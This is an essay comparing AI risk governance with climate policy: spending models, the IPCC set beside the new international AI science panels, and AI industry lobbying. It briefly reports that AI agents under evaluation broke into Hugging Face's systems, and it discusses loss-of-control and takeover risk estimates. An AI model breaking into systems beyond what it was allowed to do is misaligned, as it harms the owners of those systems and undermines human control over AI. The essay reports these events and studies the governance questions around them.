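Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In one third of the runs, the optimal spending was zero because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

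Jones's reasoning differs from the idea that any chance of extinction, however small, justifies strong action, because in his model the best amount to spend is sometimes zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar prevents more than a dollar's worth of expected loss. Under the other assumptions of the main case, it no longer does once the risk falls below roughly a third of 1%, whereas the dismal theorem has no such cut-off.

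The main case also gives no weight to future generations, so a reader can accept it without caring about the far future. Shulman and Thornley consider this a political advantage. They argue that democratic governments should not base policy on the value of all future lives, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

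The model's least certain numbers are those for how effectively spending reduces the risk. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari (2023) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised the boldness of an early version and stressed the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. If spending were one-fifth as effective as in the main case, the right amount would be zero even at a 1% risk. Climate policymakers face less doubt of this kind, because they know that burning less coal reduces warming. Advocates of AI safety spending tend to overlook the uncertainty about effectiveness. For example, the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's results to claim that spending is more than a thousand times too low. That follows only if there is enough useful work to fund with a thousand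 times more money.

### Probabilities from physics and from opinion

Climate scientists can base their estimates on physical laws, ice cores and measured temperatures, while estimates of AI catastrophe come mostly from asking people what they think. The answers vary with the question. In the survey of more than 2,500 researchers that Jones cites, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 19% estimate, from surveys of AI researchers, of the chance that loss of control leads to extinction or something similar. That is higher than the mean of 14.4% quoted earlier for AI catastrophe in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

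The experts' reasons are also open to doubt. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI, that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. It says that so much political concern should have a correspondingly strong argument behind it. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), policymakers still often defer to the experts, who include technology executives as well as computer scientists.

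Weitzman answered complaints of this kind by admitting that his own tail probabilities were "wildly uncertain" and not hard science, but he denied that anyone may treat a small, imprecise probability as zero. He argued that the vaguer our knowledge of a possible disaster, the more weight we should give it. This reduces the difference between the climate and AI cases, because estimates of extreme climate outcomes also depend on judgement.

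The climate case for insurance does not fully carry over to AI, because people doubt whether the mechanism for an AI disaster exists, not only how strong it is. If uncertainty alone justified alarm, the least understood danger would always come first. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes the objection that biological and technological risks may be even more uncertain than climate, so that people who accepted the dismal theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

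Jones's cut-off is a better reply. If a government thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the surveyed researchers' median of 5% is right, and that otherwise there is no risk, it should act on a risk of 0.5%. At that level, the optimal spending in the model is 8.3% of GDP a year. To justify doing nothing because the risk is too unlikely, the government would have to be more than 90% sure that the researchers are wrong. Doubts about whether the spending would reduce the risk are harder to answer, because they can't be settled by a survey.

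People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* puts it on "the interventionist" when basic freedoms are at stake. Weitzman put it on economists who leave unlikely catastrophes out of their calculations. Both can be right, since a government can reasonably demand less proof to fund research than to ban a technology.

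### When precaution points both ways

The precautionary principle has a mild form, in which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and a strict form, which forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The strict form causes problems when the remedy could also end in disaster. Weitzman asked whether his theorem would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". He wanted economists to compare the unlikely disasters that climate change could cause with those that its proposed solutions could cause, including nuclear power and deliberate cooling of the planet.

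The problem is worse for AI because the technology might help reduce its own dangers. A ban on advanced systems could stop researchers from using them to find flaws in other systems or to design vaccines against an engineered virus. It could also leave advanced AI to developers who ignore the ban. A rule against any action that might end in catastrophe would therefore forbid both building advanced AI and banning it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which draws lessons "from climate to AI", treats regulation as having both benefits and harms, like the technology it controls.

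Governments can reject the strict form and still do a good deal. *Adaptive Regulation* recommends rules that officials review and update as they learn, with separate planning for the extremes. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under extreme uncertainty, recommends that governments build up their own expertise and keep their options open. Governments can also fund safety research without forbidding anything, and Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for it. Someone who puts the risk at 50% will find these mild measures inadequate. But a halt needs a stronger argument than the insurance analogy, because people who buy insurance usually carry on with the activity they insure.

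### The costs of delay and the discount rate

Delaying AI would also delay any benefits it brings. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that rate, a one-year delay would cause extra deaths equal to nearly 0.4% of the population. If only people alive today count, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. That threshold would be lower if measured in years of life, because most people who die are old. In a 2024 paper, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. He also cites work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, who suggest that faster growth may be safer if it gets the world through a dangerous period more quickly.

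The result favors speed less when society has options besides taking the risk now or giving up AI for good. *The AI Dilemma*, an online summary and extension of Jones's 2024 paper, adds the possibility of pausing for safety work and of economic growth from other sources. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the dangers over time. Delay is therefore worthwhile if people use the time to make AI safer, but a pause in which nobody learns anything only postpones the benefits and the danger.

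Climate economists also disagree fiercely about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future losses. This problem mostly disappears with AI. Warming might take two or three centuries to reach a scale that would threaten civilization, according to *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* (Edwards, 2023). Over such a period, small differences in the rate have enormous effects.

| A loss of $1 million | Counts today as, at 1% a year | Counts today as, at 4% a year |
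|---|---|---|
| In 200 years | $137,000 | $390 |
| In 10 years | $905,000 | $676,000 |

If two economists disagreed about the discount rate, their estimates of the distant loss would differ by a factor of 350, but they would nearly agree about the near loss. People who expect dangerous AI within a decade can therefore make their case without settling how much future generations count. If the danger is a century away, the disagreement over the discount rate matters again.

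A nearer danger also justifies more spending each year, because there are fewer years to spend the money. In Jones's model, the optimal amount is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty. The model assumes that the money is equally well spent in both cases. That is optimistic for the five-year case, since a government would have to fund most of its safety research before it knew which kinds were useful.

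## Can the UN's climate science panel be copied for AI?

A government that wants to insure against an AI disaster needs some idea of how likely one is. For now, it has to rely mostly on expert surveys and tests that AI companies run themselves. For climate change, governments turn to the IPCC. Hassabis and others have proposed an equivalent for AI, and since 2023 governments have created two bodies that partly resemble the IPCC.

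### How the IPCC works

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments decide which reports they want and approve the outlines. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of elected scientists picks the authors, who get no pay from the IPCC. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and answered 78,007 comments.

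Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Any government can object to a sentence, but the authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a cycle of reports takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

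### What the IPCC achieved

Scientists who met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 worried that human activity was heating the planet, and governments created the IPCC in 1988. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the climate convention of 1992. In 1995 the IPCC found "a discernible human influence on global climate", a phrase that *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article published by the OECD's AI observatory, calls historic. By 2021 the IPCC called that influence unequivocal. Because governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports, their diplomats can't easily dispute the findings in negotiations.

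The IPCC's review process is slow and can still miss errors. Its Fourth Assessment Report stated in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a claim with no sound basis that got through every round of review. After the outcry, the IPCC tightened its procedures, and in 2011 it adopted a policy on conflicts of interest, 23 years after it was founded.

The world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990, which shows that governments can accept a scientific finding and still fail to act on it. The IPCC's reports may still have helped, since nobody knows how much the world would emit if the panel had never existed.

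### The proposals of 2018 and 2023

In December 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modeled on the IPCC. The United States was wary of it. By the time the project started work in 2020, with the United States as a member, it had become the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for joint projects on responsible AI. It never became the scientific authority its founders first described, and it has since merged with the OECD's work on AI.

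In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in the Financial Times that AI needs its own version of the IPCC. With several policy experts, they also published a plan for an International Panel on AI Safety. They wanted independent scientists to tell governments what AI can do and what is coming, and argued that lawmakers should understand the technology before regulating it. Both men had business interests in AI, and a plan that puts study before rules suits companies. Those interests are no reason to reject the plan, since officials who don't understand AI are likely to write poor rules.

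Hassabis made his proposal in the same month, with the panel as a first step. Slashdot quotes him as wanting to "build up from there" to an international laboratory for AI safety research, like the physics centre CERN, and perhaps eventually to an auditing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Climate policy is a discouraging precedent for this plan, because the IPCC is 38 years old and no agency inspects countries' emissions the way nuclear inspectors check reactors.

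### The International AI Safety Report

The first of the two bodies, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, produces the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the more than 100 independent experts who write it. They review what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might reduce them. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. They published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, each before an AI summit. In autumn 2025 they began issuing shorter "key updates".

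Some people who are very worried about AI find the work too timid. When Bengio announced the first key update in October 2025, the campaigner Connor Leahy called it "disheartening" that superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control were missing. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French AI safety group CeSIA, attributes the omission to experts censoring themselves. A more innocent explanation is that a short update on recent developments had little new evidence about extinction to report.

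### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024 UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, and in August 2025 the General Assembly settled its terms by consensus. TRT World reports that the UN modelled the panel partly on the IPCC. The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favour (Euronews, 2026).

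Guterres proposed the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* sets out the terms. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two. They publish one report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and can add briefs on particular topics when they choose. The UN does not review or approve their findings. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

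The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, in three months. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. They counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from codes of ethics to binding laws, and found little evidence of how well they work.

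The report's critics were mostly concerned with how the panel works. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Panel members have to disclose their interests, but the report doesn't include their declarations. The IPCC also keeps its authors' declarations confidential, though a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions from the report are not evidence of capture. They also ask why it covers catastrophic risks more fully than harm from existing systems.

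In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this omission into their policies. But the panel's members write elsewhere in the report that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment, so a careful legislator could avoid the mistake.

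### The Global Dialogue

The panel presents its work to a second new institution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member but cannot regulate or enforce anything. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) lists more than 4,200 from nearly 170 countries.

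Governments at the Dialogue had priorities other than the dangers the panel had warned about. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. CeSIA searched the 1,534 written submissions and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A word count misses submissions that describe the same danger in other terms, but the imbalance is very large.

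The legal scholars who wrote for EJIL: Talk! found few shared principles in the governments' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the main bloc of developing countries, speaking with China, didn't mention human rights. The scholars think access to the technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments. The Dialogue also has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's members have three-year terms.

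| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments, through two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | Hundreds of unpaid scientists | More than 100 experts | 40 appointed members |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The chair and the writers | The members, by "broad consensus" |
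| Rhythm | Six to seven years | Roughly yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs |
| Latest major output | Assessment completed in 2023 | Second full report, February 2026 | First report, July 2026; first brief, September 2026 |

The Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative had recommended something similar in 2024, with a slower UN process to build agreement among governments and a faster one on extreme risks. In practice the two bodies overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for its central point, the evidence dilemma. Participants in a July 2026 forum, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought international meetings were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of these two reports. Because the reports share a chair, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate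 reviews would be.

### Companies hold much of the evidence

IPCC authors work mainly from public and academic research. An oil company could keep its studies secret but could not hide the carbon dioxide in the air, whereas an AI company can withhold its test results and even the existence of a model.

*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities 15, and that the share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022. By 2025, 91% of notable models came from the private sector, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its members also write that government experts mainly see the safety data that developers choose to share, so assurance depends largely on "developer goodwill".

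The panel still had to rely on such data. Tucker and colleagues complain that its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, and that the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this. Bringing in company scientists would add knowledge but make the panel somewhat less independent. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members already work mainly for large American technology firms.

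The OECD observatory's article suggests that government AI safety institutes could act as go-betweens. They would help most if the law required companies to give them access. A body that only assesses existing research can't impose that requirement, but it can tell governments which data are missing, and a legislature could then require companies to report those data.

### Reports that go out of date within months

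The UN panel's July report cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. By November, METR's estimate was 3.6 months, below that range. At the newer rate, task length grows about tenfold between annual reports. A seven-year cycle would be too slow to track abilities that change this quickly.

The new bodies are much quicker than the IPCC was. Nearly a decade passed between the first Villach meeting and the IPCC's creation, and the first report took another two years. The UN panel published 22 months after governments agreed to create it. It has also shown that it can respond to events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel released a brief on the breach, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control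 Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The members concluded that stopping this one incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents.

Briefs come out faster than annual reports but, as Oweke points out, get less scientific scrutiny, and the panel released this brief before editing was complete. The glacier error survived several rounds of IPCC review, so mistakes will surely get into documents that a few dozen people write in weeks. However, a panel that publishes every year can correct its mistakes sooner.

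Some findings also last longer than others. A benchmark score may be out of date before the report is printed, but the finding that companies largely design their own safety tests will stay true until that practice changes. An annual report can cover the longer-lasting findings well and leave benchmark scores to a website.

### When the experts disagree about the danger

AI researchers disagree about much more than climate scientists do. According to the OECD observatory's article, their estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries.

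The IPCC uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%, and it grades its confidence by how much evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees. The July report from the UN's AI panel instead presents "a broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. They want it to set out competing views and use graded terms like the IPCC's. They are right that the report leaves something out, because readers can't tell whether a sentence has the support of all 40 members or of 25.

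Experts who can't agree on an answer may still agree on what nobody knows. According to the OECD observatory's article, even this would help governments that fear doing too little or too much. The panel's report lists examples of what its members could not say with confidence, including whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, what AI will do to jobs, and how far it raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. Although the list gives only examples, it leaves out how likely people are to lose control of AI, the question that divides experts most.

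The September brief does better on this. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It still doesn't give a finance ministry the probability of disaster it would need for a calculation like Charles Jones's. Separate estimates from the 40 members, published with the reasons for each, would be more useful to a ministry than a sentence that all of them can accept.

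### Should governments approve the text?

Line-by-line approval can weaken a report. At a 2014 session in Berlin, governments removed figures showing emissions by countries' income level from an IPCC summary, because some feared the effect on climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Oweke recalls that when UN members negotiated the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding its administration, and richer countries fiercely opposed any such influence. Morse, Trager and Lall looked for a compromise in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The detailed version, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have let an Advisory Council amend the report's wording and approve the final text by a two-thirds majority. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, a single government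 can hold up a sentence for hours. A two-thirds rule would take that power away while still giving governments a stake in the result.

The UN chose independence instead, which is a large part of why the panel could publish so quickly. But because no government has endorsed the findings, any government can ignore them without contradicting itself. Independence is probably still the better choice for a field that changes within months, because by the time delegates had agreed on every line, the findings would describe outdated systems. However, keeping governments out doesn't guarantee bluntness, since Leahy's complaint was about a document that no government had approved.

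### Agreement on the science is not enough

When the panel's report came out, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," and advised governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Both statements would also have applied to climate change in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. Governments can also act before the science is settled. They signed the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica.

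CeSIA's head argues in a post that research is no longer the main obstacle to AI safety, because companies and governments aren't applying the good practices that already exist. The head asks readers to discount this argument because CeSIA does advocacy. But the head also blames the inaction on policymakers who have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and a UN report is one way to start that conversation.

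Shared science may still achieve more in AI than in climate policy. Even a country that expects climate disaster can gain by leaving emission cuts to others, whereas rivals in an AI race can have a selfish reason to hold back once both believe that disaster is likely. A panel that both believed could therefore change what they do.

The UN's AI panel could play the climate panel's role only if both the United States and China believed its findings. Each country has two scientists on the AI panel, but of the two, only China voted for it. The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, so its members can't assess the military advantage that each country fears the other will gain.

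## What do AI campaigners take from the fight over climate policy?

Climate campaigners blame fossil fuel companies for part of the long delay in cutting emissions. AI campaigners draw on this history when they accuse AI companies of acting like oil and tobacco companies. They also study the climate movement in the hope of getting results sooner.

### What tobacco and oil companies did

In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because they feared that new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that they decided to keep asking for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo that summed up the method.

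The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway quote that memo in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). According to Teagarden's (2018) summary of the book, the industry needed respected scientists to spread the doubt. It recruited Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences who knew almost nothing about the harm from smoking. Seitz and a few like-minded physicists were later active in similar disputes, including the one over global warming. They did no original research on any of these subjects. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists acted mainly for political reasons, seeing regulation as a step towards socialism.

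Exxon had good climate research of its own. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were consistent with later warming, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). On a measure of forecasting skill, the forecasts that Exxon's scientists modelled themselves averaged 72%, while those that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. The case against Exxon rests on the contradiction between this research and the company's public statements, which exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models.

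### How far AI companies resemble them

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest thinks AI companies are also knowingly misleading the public. In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) points to the many companies that have lied to sell their products and sees no reason to assume that AI companies are different. That is a good reason for suspicion, but the evidence against Exxon was much stronger because it came from the company's own files. The lack of such files for AI may not mean much, because journalists found Exxon's memos only in 2015, nearly forty years after the earliest forecasts.

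So far, there is better evidence that AI companies don't know enough about their own systems. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Exxon, by contrast, understood its product's effects and denied them. If the complaint is right, OpenAI could not have warned anyone in time, however honest it was.

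The parallel in lobbying is easier to document. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, six companies employed 307 lobbyists, or one for every two members of Congress by Fortune's (2026) calculation. In Brussels, the European Commission held 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that over a quarter of all lobbyists now work on AI, though its count includes those employed by nonprofits.

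These figures measure access, which companies use for different purposes. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supported a proposed ten-year ban on American states passing their own AI rules, which the Senate rejected. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on issues including safety standards and export controls.

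The industry was also divided in the 2026 midterm elections, when it funded two rival networks of super PACs. These groups can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures below are from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
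| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending on Alex Bores, co-author of a New York AI law | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on one was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

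The election results are a poor measure of the networks' influence. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were already favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing likely winners rewards loyal politicians and makes a network look powerful. Much of a network's leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of it, which the losses of 2026 probably reduced.

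Campaigners also object to voluntary pledges that take the place of law. An article on illuminem, a sustainability website, compares AI companies' transparency reports and audits with greenwashing, in which companies publish glossy disclosures but don't cut their emissions. The rating group SaferAI, whose scores CeSIA's head cites in the *bottleneck* post, gives no AI company more than 35% for managing its risks. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%, so the companies could do a good deal better without any new research.

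### Why would a company advertise its own danger?

An obvious weakness of the comparison with oil is that leaders of AI companies have warned for years that their own technology could kill everyone. Steffen illustrates the difference by asking readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. Kayser-Bril adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe. Observers offer three main explanations for the AI leaders' warnings: they believe them, the warnings help them sell, or the warnings help them get the rules they want.

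The best evidence for sincerity is that some of the warnings came before there was much to sell. The lawsuit quotes Elon Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014. It also quotes a February 2015 blog post, written ten months before OpenAI was founded, in which Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Employees sound worried too. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that most of the staff agreed with him and "do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

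That last quotation comes from Stoller (2026), *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, which argues that the alarm is useful to AI companies. The essay notes that the panic grew just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation in the trillions, although AI companies are probably unprofitable and face cheap Chinese competition. Saying that a product might end civilization also makes it sound very powerful. Steffen likewise suspects that some people describe worst cases to make their expertise or shares seem more valuable.

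But the warnings have also hurt the companies. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who says the companies underestimated the public's dislike of systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all." Leading the Future's backers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Andreessen Horowitz said the network would support politicians who understand the promise of AI, which suggests the firm doesn't think danger is the best way to promote the technology.

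Kayser-Bril favors the third explanation. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, which threatened the companies' profits. Talk of extinction made these harms look small and suggested that only the companies could control their own creations. By September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the words of the extinction statement, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. In Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026), Public Citizen similarly accuses the companies of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after they had blocked regulation.

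The sequence of events is consistent with this account, but also with von der Leyen simply finding the warnings convincing. The account explains the companies' behavior better than that of the academics who signed the same statement and had nothing to sell. All three motives can exist in one person, and probably do. A company's support for a binding rule that it did not write and that would cost it money would be a better test than any speech.

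Warning openly about AI has legal consequences that denying climate change did not have. American product liability cases often depend on whether a company could foresee the harm, and punitive damages on whether it knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) observes that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves. It predicts that company lawyers will press for less candour, although the companies can also argue that they warned the public and tried to limit the harm. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes a wave of such cases, including Florida's against OpenAI. If plaintiffs win mainly by quoting the warnings, AI companies could learn to behave more like Exxon. A legal duty to report incidents and test results would reduce that danger, because a company could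 no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.

Exposing what Exxon knew was useful to climate campaigners because the company had told the public something else. AI companies openly say they see a danger, so AI campaigners have little to gain from proving it and instead have to persuade governments to act on it.

### Lessons from the climate movement

One lesson is to build organisations that last. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) takes the American Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 as its model. The act promised hundreds of billions of dollars to cut emissions, and many of its details came from groups that had spent years designing policies and getting to know politicians. The essay argues that AI campaigners could start building such groups before they agree on a policy, and that small early wins, such as a rule on labelling AI-generated content, would create momentum.

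The essay assumed that the really serious risks were some way off, which is harder to assume now. Its model also looks weaker. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits, so decades of work produced a law that lasted about three years in its original form. The lesson about organisations still holds, because laws need defending after they pass, but those organisations need supporters in both parties.

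There are few AI safety groups. CeSIA's head counts about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people working on AI safety governance, while the UN climate convention has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. Those observers include business associations and universities, but the gap would still be very large without them.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner who spent the summer of 2026 reading about AI safety, offers five more lessons. One is that facts and fear don't persuade. Climate advocates spent years improving their graphs and repeating that 97% of scientists agreed. Their constant talk of doom left many people in denial or feeling helpless. AI campaigners may be making the same mistake by leading with bioweapons and coups. When Anthropic asked people about their worries, 64% named job loss and only 27% AI that escapes control.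 At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, the loudest applause was for a call to act on AI's effects on children.

CeSIA's head gives nearly the opposite advice, complaining in the *bottleneck* post that campaigners who privately fear extinction won't mention it to officials. About ten organisations once wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that referred to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, and CeSIA refused to sign it. Both pieces of advice can be right if campaigners talk to voters about jobs and to ministers about loss of control. But a campaign that wins support by talking about children may get a law about child safety rather than loss of control. According to the post, governments at the last G7 meeting gave priority to child safety and left loss of control out of the ministerial declaration.

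*Notes* also warns against writing off China, and adds that American AI companies may find talk of a race with China convenient when they want to avoid rules at home. China refused binding climate targets for years and helped wreck the Copenhagen summit of 2009. It now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, though it is still the largest emitter. This example shows that a country's position can change, but China had a commercial reason to change because it could sell solar panels. Restraint on AI would give it nothing comparable to export, so a change there would depend more on whether China's leaders came to fear the technology.

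Climate campaigners also resisted talking about adaptation, which they saw as giving up. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", and adaptation remained underfunded for decades. *Notes* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society needs to prepare for the systems that nobody stops. That is sound advice for misuse and job losses, where preparation can limit the damage, but it would help less against a superintelligence that has escaped control.

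Resources adds a lesson from energy projects, that developers should give local people a share of the benefits. A large solar farm in Indiana overcame strong opposition and now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and rent. Local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of investment in American data centers, and the article advises AI developers to hire locally and avoid large tax breaks. It also recommends wage insurance for displaced workers and a public wealth fund funded by taxes on AI. This advice is useful to people who want AI's growth to be fair, but campaigners who want to slow AI down may prefer the opposition. Stan notes that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. However, people who object to noise and electricity bills may be satisfied if the company builds somewhere else.

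CeSIA's head thinks research is no longer the main obstacle and draws the more general lesson that campaigners should put political will first. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the head thinks advocates should outnumber researchers. Climate policy offers some support for this view, since economists have recommended a carbon price for decades and the federal government still doesn't have one. The head's post also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since reduced the estimated benefit. Part of that benefit also comes from the time an agreement would give researchers, so the estimates show that research needs time only politics can provide, not that it matters less.

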